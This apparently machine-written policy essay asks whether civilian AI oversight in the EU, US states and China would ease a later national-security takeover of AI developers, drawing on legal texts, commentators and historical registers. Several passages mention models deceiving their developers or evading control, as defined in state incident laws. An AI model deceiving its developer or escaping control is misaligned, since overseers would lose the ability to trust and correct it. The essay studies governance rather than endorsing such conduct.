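# Civilian AI Oversight and the Risk of a National-Security Takeover

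## What do civilian AI regulators collect and control?

Civilian AI oversight is the supervision of companies that build advanced AI models by government agencies outside the armed forces and the intelligence services. Most of it is recent. The United States government began to demand reports from AI developers in 2023, the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted statutes of their own. A civilian oversight system has four parts:

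- Compute reporting is a duty on developers or cloud providers to tell government about large training runs or computing clusters.
- A model registry is an official list of AI models with facts about each, such as developer, size and test results.
- An incident channel is a set route by which developers report dangerous failures, breaches or misuse to government.
- Laboratory access is the right or agreed practice of outside evaluators to test models, or work inside a developer, before release.

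Critics object that civilian AI oversight systems, whatever their builders intend, would make it easier for security agencies to take control of AI later. Security agencies are intelligence services, defence ministries and the parts of other departments that exercise national-security powers. In a takeover, they would gain the power to direct what AI developers build, release or withhold, with or without state ownership. The strength of this objection depends partly on which firms report, to whom, how often, and whether the agency that receives a report can stop a firm from acting or can only read what it submits.

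Few firms fall under these laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All three laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or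 evades control. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases in its main duties over 2027 and 2028. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

### Compute reporting

The most ambitious compute-reporting requirements lasted fifteen months. President Biden created them in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to steer industry towards military needs. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the federal government about the training, how it was secured, who held the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), and the results of safety tests. Anyone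 who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. The interim threshold for a cluster was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to finish a 10^26 run in about twelve days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, would have required companies to report every quarter on their large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before a final rule had been issued, which removed the instruction the proposal was meant to carry out. Neither the order nor the proposed rule would have let the department halt a training run; it could only request information and penalise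 companies that did not answer.

The Biden order's scheme has ended, but its threshold of 10^26 operations survives in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order, and California and New York use the same figure. The state laws, however, use it only to determine who is covered. No state statute requires a developer to declare how much computing power it used or where its clusters are, so a regulator learns from a filing that the firm has crossed the threshold but little else about its hardware.

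The EU has a reporting requirement in force that is based on computing power. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice covers the model and does not provide a map of data centres, which the Biden order's reporting rule for computing clusters would have produced.

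### Model registries

The EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, drawing on the notifications it receives. The Commission can also add a model on its own initiative, with computing power as only one of several criteria. For models behind AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), it has indicated that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. Once a model is designated, its provider must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

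New York and Illinois will keep lists of developers but not of individual models. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, its addresses in the state, its principal owners (anyone with 5 percent or more, if the company is privately held) and three contact people. The main contact must handle inquiries under the act from the regulator "or other governmental entities". Developers must file a new statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and in both states whenever ownership of the model changes. Both regulators will publish the list of filers without the contact details.

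In both states, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement and a paid-up share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but neither statute lists a ground on which the regulator could reject a complete filing. The penalty for ignoring the duty is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest firm covered, so a company would file because filing is easy. The open-ended part of the form matters more to the takeover objection than the fine does. In both states the statement must contain "all the information required by" the regulator, and the New York office may also consider further reporting requirements by regulation. The list of questions can therefore grow without a new act of the legislature.

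California keeps no such list but requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses, restrictions on its use, the results of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. According to a bill analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risk. However, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach and raised the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

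### Incident channels

All four jurisdictions have adopted incident reporting, but their rules differ greatly. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company then provides an update every four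 weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within sixty days after that. The reports cover the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective steps and the root cause. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Incident reports to American states contain much less information. A report gives the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and, under the reporting forms that the states must set up, whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. California allows fifteen days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow seventy-two hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury,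 developers in all three states must report within twenty-four hours to an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement agency.

The three statutes define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, as any of four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under this definition, but a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report the theft to Brussels.

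Large developers must also send the three states a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. By default, these summaries go every three months to the regulator that handles incidents. They may prove more revealing than the incident reports because they concern models the public has not seen and arrive even when nothing has gone wrong. California and Illinois let regulators share incident reports with the federal government, among other recipients, and New York lets them share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities." Confidentiality rules may limit this sharing.

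Each state statute provides for the state to designate a federal reporting law that is at least as strict, after which developers can meet their state incident-reporting duty by complying with the federal law. New York still requires them to send the state a copy of each report at the same time, but California and Illinois do not. If the federal government set up its own incident-reporting channel, most of the reports could go there without any state repealing its law.

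Regulators can't use any of these channels to give orders to developers. They can seek penalties if an incident report is late or missing, but the incident provisions don't let them make a company switch off its model, however alarming the report.

### Laboratory access

Only the European Union has written a right of access to AI models into law. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk across the Union. It must first consult the board of member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting access. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Its implementing regulation lists access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including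 source code". The draft was more detailed. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the kinds of access a decision could demand included internal access, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final text entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and also covers the choice of experts, the protection of confidential information and the proceedings that can end in a fine.

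The Commission can enforce its requests with fines, and a provider that refuses access risks up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request, backed by the same fines, that a provider restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. This is the only clear power to forbid in the four bodies of law. It covers the sale and supply of a model in Europe, but does not let the Commission direct a training run in California or tell a company what to build.

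From 2028, Illinois will instead require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of their published documents. A developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may forbid notes and copies. Illinois officials receive a redacted audit report, not the underlying material. California and New York grant no such access and only require developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

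Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain has developed through agreements with companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has similar arrangements. These evaluators may see more of an unreleased model than any state regulator does, but they have no statutory power to delay its release.

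### How civilian are the civilian agencies?

The Commerce Department is a civilian agency that also does security work. It compiles economic statistics, sets technical standards and issues patents, but its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad and employs criminal investigators to enforce those decisions. If the 2024 rule had taken effect, the bureau would also have received the quarterly reports on training runs, under a statute meant for mobilisation. The bureau acts as a security agency when it administers export controls. The standards institute that tests models is not a security agency, but it answers to the same secretary, so a transfer of data between the two would stay within one chain of command.

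State governments also blur the line between civilian and security agencies. In Illinois, incident reports go to the attorney general and to a single agency called the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. California's Office of Emergency Services absorbed the state's homeland security office in 2009. New York moved the other way. Before the RAISE Act's final amendment, developers would have had to report to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amendment, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 27 March 2026, which put a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. The information barely changed with the recipient, so a legislature can evidently send the same reports to an agency less focused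 on security.

Civilian regulators also see little of security agencies' dealings with developers. All three states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the risks that developers must assess, and California's statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A California regulator could therefore have a developer's quarterly risk summaries and still know nothing about its work for the Pentagon.

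### What a later controller could use

By "commandeering", the objection means a security agency turning an existing civilian system to its own purposes. An agency that wanted to do this would look for data about developers, access to them and the power to give them orders. The table covers the laws as of October 2026 and the lapsed federal compute-reporting scheme.

| Part | Data | Points of entry | Power to command |
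|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | EU: notice that a model has crossed the threshold. Lapsed US scheme: training runs, holders of weights, test results, location and size of clusters | EU notification route; no general federal duty in the United States since January 2025 | None over training; penalties for failure to report |
| Model registry | EU: list of models with systemic risk. New York and Illinois: developers, owners, addresses, contacts | Named contact people; forms to which regulators can add questions | EU: designation brings further duties. New York and Illinois: small daily fines, no stated ground to refuse a filing |
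| Incident channel | EU: detailed accounts and root causes. States: short statements, plus periodic summaries of risk from internal use | 24-hour route to law enforcement; onward transmission to other agencies; clauses that allow a federal channel to stand in | None over the model; penalties for late or missing reports |
| Laboratory access | EU: test results and possibly source code. Illinois: redacted audit reports. US and UK institutes: results of agreed tests | EU: interfaces, code and appointed experts. Illinois: private auditors on the premises | EU: fines for refusal, and restriction, withdrawal or recall from the European market. Elsewhere: none |

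## How does the takeover objection work, and who makes it?

People who make the takeover objection can accept that civilian regulators have little power to command. What worries them is that the regulators' systems would make control cheaper for a security agency that comes along later. Few of them state the argument in full, and it is easiest to examine as five premises:

1. Security agencies will at some point want to direct what AI developers build, release or withhold.
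2. Control has costs. An agency must find the developers that matter, understand their models, get inside, and have legal authority to give orders.
3. A civilian oversight system pays part of those costs in advance.
4. The legal limits on the system, such as confidentiality rules and narrow statutory purposes, will not hold in a crisis.
5. The saving is large enough to change what officials do, so a takeover becomes likelier or lasts longer.

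The four tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. Finding the leading developers takes almost no effort, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advertise what they build. Compute reporting would be more useful to an agency looking for a newcomer or an undisclosed cluster. Understanding a model is harder, because the agency needs test results and people who can interpret them. Evaluators' findings and developers' periodic summaries of risk from internal use would save some of that work. Getting into a developer's systems requires accounts, credentials and staff who know how those systems fit together, all of which outside evaluators acquire during normal testing.

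Legal authority may be the largest obstacle to a takeover in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine two proposals for strong control, licensing models and classifying AI research. They find that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation, but that each proposal could be challenged on several legal grounds, including administrative law. An agency has to show that it holds the power it is using, and the courts can review how it used that power. A statute that let a civilian regulator license models would settle much of the question of authority in advance. The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois settle very little of it, so most of the reduction in this obstacle would come from a licensing regime that does not yet exist.

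### A law written for AI

Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcast host, makes the argument about authority in the essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026). He wrote it in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened the company with two statutes. One, from a 2018 defence bill, was meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. The other was the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law behind Biden's reporting scheme. Patel reasons that if officials can turn laws that have nothing to do with AI against an AI company, they would do worse with a regulatory apparatus built for AI.

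Patel's argument depends mainly on the vagueness of terms that AI safety advocates use, such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". He thinks an ambitious leader could read almost anything into them, and writes that putting them into law hands a future despot "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model deceptive and forbid its release if it told users that the government's tariffs were misguided. They could call it a threat to national security if it would not help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk if it refused an order on moral grounds.

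These examples fit a regulator that can block a model's release. Patel has such a regulator in mind because Anthropic had suggested that the most advanced AI might need something closer to nuclear or financial regulation. The examples fit the American state laws badly, since those laws tie catastrophic risk to mass casualties or very costly damage and do not let any regulator block a release. An official would have to ignore the text of that definition to apply it to a model's opinion of tariffs. Patel still counts state legislation as part of the danger and criticises Anthropic for opposing a moratorium on it, but he does not explain how a report filed with California's government would give the Pentagon more power. His worry applies better to Europe, where the Commission can already restrict or recall a model.

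Parts of the essay also weaken its conclusion. Patel lists ways a president can already pressure a reluctant developer: permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the companies that supply the developer's chips and funding. The more effective these are, the less an AI regulator would add to the president's power. He also expects open-source models to match the best commercial ones within about a year. An agency that wanted cheap surveillance could then use an open model without involving the leading developers, although it would still need control over a developer to block a release.

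In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel concedes that the military may refuse to buy from a company that keeps a veto over how it uses the product, that some regulation may be inevitable, and that coordination could reduce some of the risks. If only one organisation could build robot armies, he would not want it to be a private company. But he cannot design a regulator that would not tempt a government to seize control through it. He would rather have laws against specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws that limit the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended regulation against Silicon Valley libertarians in an August 2026 quarrel, which Fortune covered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A post that The Code reproduces compares fair institutions to courts, which protect the vulnerable better than mobs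 do.

### Older statutes and control points

The complaint about stretched statutes predates Patel's essay. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”* (2024), a statement to a House subcommittee, the free-market policy analyst Adam Thierer objected that President Biden's executive order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law that Congress wrote to encourage production into a means of curtailing it. He cited a letter in which twenty state attorneys general accused the administration of trying to centralise control over a technology that private companies were developing.

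Biden had used the Act only to demand information. Two years after Thierer testified, officials of the next administration threatened to use it against Anthropic for a different purpose. The timing suggests a link between Biden's order and the threat, but Patel does not make that connection, and the Act has been available to every president since Truman.

Thierer had made a broader charge before the order existed. On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023), he wrote that policymakers were guarding against a hypothetical danger from powerful AI by creating a "very real" one, authoritarian government control over computation and science. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he also warned of the "Orwellian" surveillance needed to stop people training frontier systems without permission. This argument is strong because a government can enforce licences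 only if it can detect unlicensed training. Licensing therefore requires compute reporting, and a security agency could use the same reports to find targets. The duties now in force fall well short of that, since developers do not have to tell state regulators where their clusters are.

Thierer would have existing agencies police the results of AI systems, sector by sector, with powers they already hold, such as product recalls and fraud law. That would avoid a central file on developers, but it would leave many officials with some power over them. Officials sometimes use general powers beyond their original purpose, as the Pentagon did when it used two old statutes against Anthropic.

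Thierer's think tank, the R Street Institute, has applied similar reasoning to government ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the government should own half of each large AI company, and news reports had described talks between Trump administration officials and developers about taking shares. R Street's essay predicts that under such arrangements "control points will multiply", giving officials more ways to influence what a firm does. As recent examples, it cites the Trump administration using its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatening to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage.

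In both cases, officials could withhold a decision or revoke a licence, and a reporting duty gives them neither power. Civilian officials misused their own powers, and no security agency took part. The cases are therefore better evidence that politicians will abuse licensing than that spies or generals will take over a register. R Street itself accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a more sensible way to deal with concerns about AI.

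The policy writer Dean Ball has a related worry about regulating too early. As Wiblin summarises it, early regulation could lock in the wrong tools, such as rules triggered by computing power, and leave them under the control of institutions that AI interests have captured. Ball opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law in 2024. Despite his worry about lock-in, he supported Senate Bill 53, a disclosure law, the following year, after a new generation of models impressed him.

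### Visibility as the first stage of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that Biden's reporting scheme, though nothing like a seizure, set a precedent. It "normalized a crucial principle" that the largest models and computing clusters are matters of national security, and that the state may look into them as it would not look into ordinary private property. The essay predicts that American control will grow in stages, starting with reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of clusters. The government would then gain a say over risky deployments and the release of model weights, followed by classified development, secure facilities and government direction of computing capacity. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed officials, or after a crisis.

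The essay favours more oversight, although a critic of civilian oversight could use this sequence unchanged. It lists four events that could push Washington towards the later stages: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, military dependence on private models, a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and "loss of visibility", when regulators learn too late about a training run or a jump in capability. It concludes that both the United States and China need enough oversight and transparency to keep either from deciding that seizure is the only option left. On this account, visibility is the first stage of control but also protects against the last, and the essay does not estimate which effect is larger.

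Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, describe the stages in more detail. They use the term for a government gradually increasing its control over an industry through policy, without taking full ownership. They list thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which run from mild to severe. The set for computing power starts with mandatory reporting of chips and clusters, moves on to caps and permits, and ends with government ownership of major clusters. Another starts with disclosure of large training runs and proceeds through prior approval and licensing to a ban. A third starts with monitoring of a developer's operations and ends with permanent government liaisons inside the laboratory. Three of the four parts of a civilian oversight system are therefore among the milder options, and the fourth, model registries, is similar to the reporting duties.

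Cheng and Katzke say they are describing what they expect the American government to do, not recommending it. Critics can still read their ladders as a claim that each step makes the next easier to reach. But in their model, rising concern about national security drives every step, and reporting tends to come early because it is the mildest response, so the steps need not cause one another. The order of events would be the same whether reporting helped bring about prior approval or simply came before it.

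*Soft Nationalization* also argues that full nationalisation is unlikely because it would be so expensive. When the paper was written, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had built their business plans around AI. A reader commenting under the paper doubted that this would matter to a government truly alarmed about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles. The reply was that ownership would add little if officials could already get the kinds of control they wanted.

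### Cost and habit

The objection rests on two claims. The first is that civilian oversight makes a takeover easier because it leaves behind files, contacts, testing tools and legal powers that a security agency can use. The second is that oversight changes what people expect. Developers get used to answering the government's questions, lawyers can point to an earlier case, and the public stops finding state involvement strange. Patel and Thierer mainly make the first claim, especially about authority, while the Cairo Review's claim about a new principle falls under the second.

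If a legislature abolished a reporting scheme and destroyed its records, most of the cost saving would disappear, apart from what former staff remembered, but the habit could survive. The remedies also differ. A confidentiality firewall (a statutory rule against passing data to other agencies or using it for other purposes) limits what a security agency can take over but does nothing about the precedent. A clause that ends the scheme after a few years might weaken both.

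The end of Biden's scheme is a weak test of the habit claim. Once the scheme had lapsed, a security agency had no flow of compute reports to take over, but the federal government was still interested in unreleased models. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary way for developers to give the government access to new models for thirty days before release. A supporter of the habit claim could say that the earlier scheme made this order easier to adopt. But the essay also links the order to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and that alarm could have produced the order without any precedent.

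### A model with invented numbers

A small model helps show when reducing the burden of control would matter. Let V be the value officials place on controlling AI developers, and let C be the burden of control on them, including money, political trouble and legal risk. A takeover happens when V is greater than C. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic and don't estimate any real probability.

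Suppose V is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and C is 80. Officials then take control in 20% of cases. If an oversight system cuts C to 70, they take control in 30%. Cutting the cost by one-eighth raises the chance of a takeover by half.

Now suppose that the system also calms officials, because they can see what developers are doing and no longer imagine the worst, so V runs only from 0 to 80. With C at 70, a takeover happens only when V is above 70, which is 12.5% of cases. That is a lower chance than with no oversight, even though control has become easier.

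If V is spread evenly from 0 to a maximum M, and C is smaller than M, the chance of a takeover is 1 − C/M. With C at 70, the chance returns to its original 20% when M is 87.5. If oversight calms officials enough to bring M below 87.5, a takeover becomes less likely on balance, but if M stays above that, it becomes more likely. The objection therefore depends on how much reports and inspections would reassure officials, as well as on the drop in C. They might even alarm officials, since an incident report about a model that escaped its developer's control would lower C by showing an agency where to go and raise V by giving it a reason to act.

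The effect of a ten-point reduction in C also depends on where C starts. If officials could already use contracts, permits and old statutes so easily that C was only 20, the reduction would raise the chance that they act from 80% to 90%, a much smaller proportional rise. In an emergency that pushed V to somewhere between 90 and 190, officials would act whether C was 80 or 70. The comment under *Soft Nationalization* amounts to a prediction that a government alarmed about superintelligence would be in that position.

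A saving could still prolong a takeover that would have happened anyway. Suppose officials reconsider the takeover at the end of each year, with V again falling anywhere from 0 to 100, and keep control only if V exceeds the yearly cost of running the program. If that cost is 40, they give up control in 40% of reviews and the takeover lasts two and a half years on average. If inherited staff and reporting forms reduce the cost to 30, the average rises to about three years and four months.

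### The facts each premise needs

The premise that security agencies will want control needs evidence that officials have tried to direct developers. Buying models or using them for espionage is weaker evidence, because an agency can do both as a customer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the premise because the Pentagon threatened the company, which goes beyond taking its business elsewhere.

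To show that taking control of AI is difficult and that civilian oversight makes it easier, a critic has to compare what regulators hold with what security agencies already have. If intelligence services can learn as much from cloud providers, defence contracts and their own testing, a regulator's files help them little. The comparison has to cover each kind of difficulty, because an oversight system that greatly helps agencies understand models may not help them gain authority over those models.

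As a precedent for legal limits failing, Patel cites the National Security Agency's use of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law, to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret court order. This case shows that limits can fail. To show that they would fail in a crisis, a critic also has to count the cases in which a statute, a court or an official who refused to cooperate prevented improper access to data.

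Evidence is hardest to find for the claim that the saving would change what officials do. Ideally, researchers would compare industries that entered an emergency under civilian oversight with similar industries that did not, and see which ones governments took over and for how long. But takeovers are rare, and governments tend to oversee the industries that already worry them, so oversight and takeover could be correlated across industries even if neither caused the other.

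## Does registering AI models make developers easier to command?

Takeovers of whole industries are rare, but governments have listed people, land and property for centuries, and historians have studied how rulers used the lists. The best-known theory is in the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott calls a society legible when officials can see it in standard, countable form. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' names, wealth or whereabouts. He argues that much of modern government began as an effort to change that, so that rulers could tax people, conscript them and prevent revolts. On this view, a model registry is a small step toward making AI developers legible to the state.

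Surnames are one of his main examples. A medieval English tax collector might find that nine men in ten shared six first names, so clerks wrote down a second name for each man and made one up if he gave none. In 1427, officials in Florence tried to list everyone with their property and age, but failed because of resistance and cost. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines assigned surnames from an alphabetical catalogue and forbade officials to accept any document without them. He expected to spend up to 20,000 pesos on the new registers and to raise 100,000 to 200,000 pesos a year from them.

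Standard measures and maps served the same ends. A *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil, so ministers struggled to compare harvests or prices between districts. Cadastral maps show who holds each plot of land, so tax offices knew whom to bill. Scott adds that these maps also changed ownership. Once courts and tax collectors treated a map as the authority, the person named on it became the owner, whatever arrangements villagers had made among themselves.

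A government can harm its subjects even when it knows little about them. The French crown in the seventeenth century had little idea what each community could afford, and no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. To cover the gap, the crown forced people to lend it money, sold offices and quartered soldiers in towns, often ruining them. Legibility also has plainly good uses. Scott mentions the network of sample hospitals through which American health officials first identified Legionnaires' disease and AIDS.

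Scott also argues that legibility does not do great harm by itself. Disasters such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers also required an ambitious ideology of planning, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. But those were attempts to redesign whole societies, and taking control of a few companies is a much smaller job. Officials frightened by a new model would not need a grand plan. Their willingness to use force and the weakness of any resistance would matter more, and Scott observes that wars and economic collapses tend to bring both. The need for these conditions therefore protects developers least in an emergency, which is when critics of oversight expect a takeover.

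### The Dutch population register

Historians who think registers can be deadly often cite the German-occupied Netherlands. The case is relevant to AI only because it shows how lists help people find others. Nothing that could happen to an AI company compares with the murder of the Dutch Jews.

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1938 they held a card for each resident and updated it whenever someone moved. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) recounts that the German occupiers first wanted to extract a list of Jews from these cards. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant in charge of the registers, told them it would not work, because the cards recorded membership of a Jewish congregation but not ancestry, and tracing everyone's grandparents would take years. In January 1941 the Germans instead ordered everyone with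 at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their mayor. Lentz drafted the instructions. Very few people failed to register, and many assumed that officials could easily find the information in existing files.

The registration took about four months. By early May only twelve of the 1,050 municipalities had yet to report. Lentz's office processed the forms on a rented punch-card machine and counted 140,001 people whom the Nazis classed as full Jews. Clerks marked their cards with a J and a small clip so they could find them quickly. Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map, which Scott reproduces, with one dot for every ten Jews. In 1942 mayors supplied fresh lists of addresses, and the occupiers and the Dutch police used such records to summon most Jews or take them from their homes.

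Only 27 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands survived the Holocaust, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). The historian J.C.H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, gives most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete registers and hard-to-forge identity cards. Lentz had designed the card too, which became compulsory in 1941 and carried a photograph and a fingerprint. The Nazis and the Dutch police also used it to track down resistance fighters and people avoiding forced labour (Anne Frank House, *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*).

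Tammes tested Blom's kind of explanation in two ways, first by comparing 21 countries and territories that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where officials registered Jews before the deportations, the share killed ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in Kavala, in northern Greece. Of the four territories with no registration, Denmark lost fewer than one Jew in ten and the other three lost more than nine in ten. Overall, the share killed rose by 10.6 percentage points with each step from full registration to partial to none. The theory predicts the opposite, although chance alone would produce a slope that large about one time in five.

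He also compared Dutch municipalities. They all used the same system and none obstructed it, yet survival varied widely. In Croes's figures, 12 percent of the 430 Jews in Winschoten survived and 52 percent of the 1,264 in Enschede. Survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German. Tammes concludes that registration by itself had no significant effect on how effectively the Nazis persecuted the Jews.

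His tests don't fully support that conclusion. Every Dutch municipality had the register, so comparing them cannot show whether it raised the death toll everywhere. The comparison between countries mixes western Europe, where police went from address to address, with eastern Europe, where shooting squads murdered whole communities near their homes. Tammes also describes one case in which the paperwork probably led to deaths. In the 1941 registration, 18,886 people classed as full Jews appeared to have a non-Jewish spouse, which later became a ground for exemption from deportation. Lentz's office thought the number unreliable, the occupiers demanded new declarations, and only about 9,500 people had made one by the end of November 1942. Tammes writes that without the count, thousands more might have qualified.

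Persecutors in eastern Europe could manage without a register, because many Jews in Lithuania and Poland lived close together and neighbours or local police were often willing to point them out. A list was more useful in a western city, where an official had to pick out individual households among hundreds of thousands of people. In 1942, American officials also used census data to locate Japanese Americans. Even a good list did not guarantee that persecutors would find the people on it. An SS officer in Rome had the Jewish community's membership list, another from the interior ministry and a map of the city, but rumours of the raid had spread and many people had already fled or hidden.

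Dutch officials had not recorded the fact the occupiers most wanted, but collecting it took only a few months. Leaving a question off a form gives little protection if a later government takes over the office that issues the form. The same would be true of an AI regulator that does not ask about computing clusters today.

### China's algorithm registry

China has the closest AI precedent. Its internet regulator and censor, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has written a series of rules for public-facing algorithms, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces from recommendation systems to generative AI. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created a registry for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, companies had to file the form of their service,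 its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-evaluation report. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes the stated aims of filing as making algorithms transparent and protecting users.

China's 2022 rules describe a notification system. A company files within ten working days after launching its service, and the regulator then has thirty working days to issue a number if the papers are complete. The only ground the rules give for refusal is incomplete papers. On paper, the registry was no more a licensing system than the New York and Illinois lists are.

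The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. Public services that could shape opinion now needed a security assessment as well as a filing. Companies must name the staff responsible and describe their security controls, monitoring and emergency procedures, according to Sabio's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* reports that they must also show how the product avoids 31 categories of risk, from age and gender discrimination to violating "core socialist values". The local office forwards the application to the central regulator, and the product appears in the registry only after final approval.

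Scholars disagree about whether China's registration requirement amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, cites lawyers who say that many firms now only have to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment finds that regulators in practice began to treat registration more like licensing. They may disagree partly because they are describing different firms. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* distinguishes a full filing, for companies that build, fine-tune or host their own models, from a simpler registration for applications that use a model that has already been filed.

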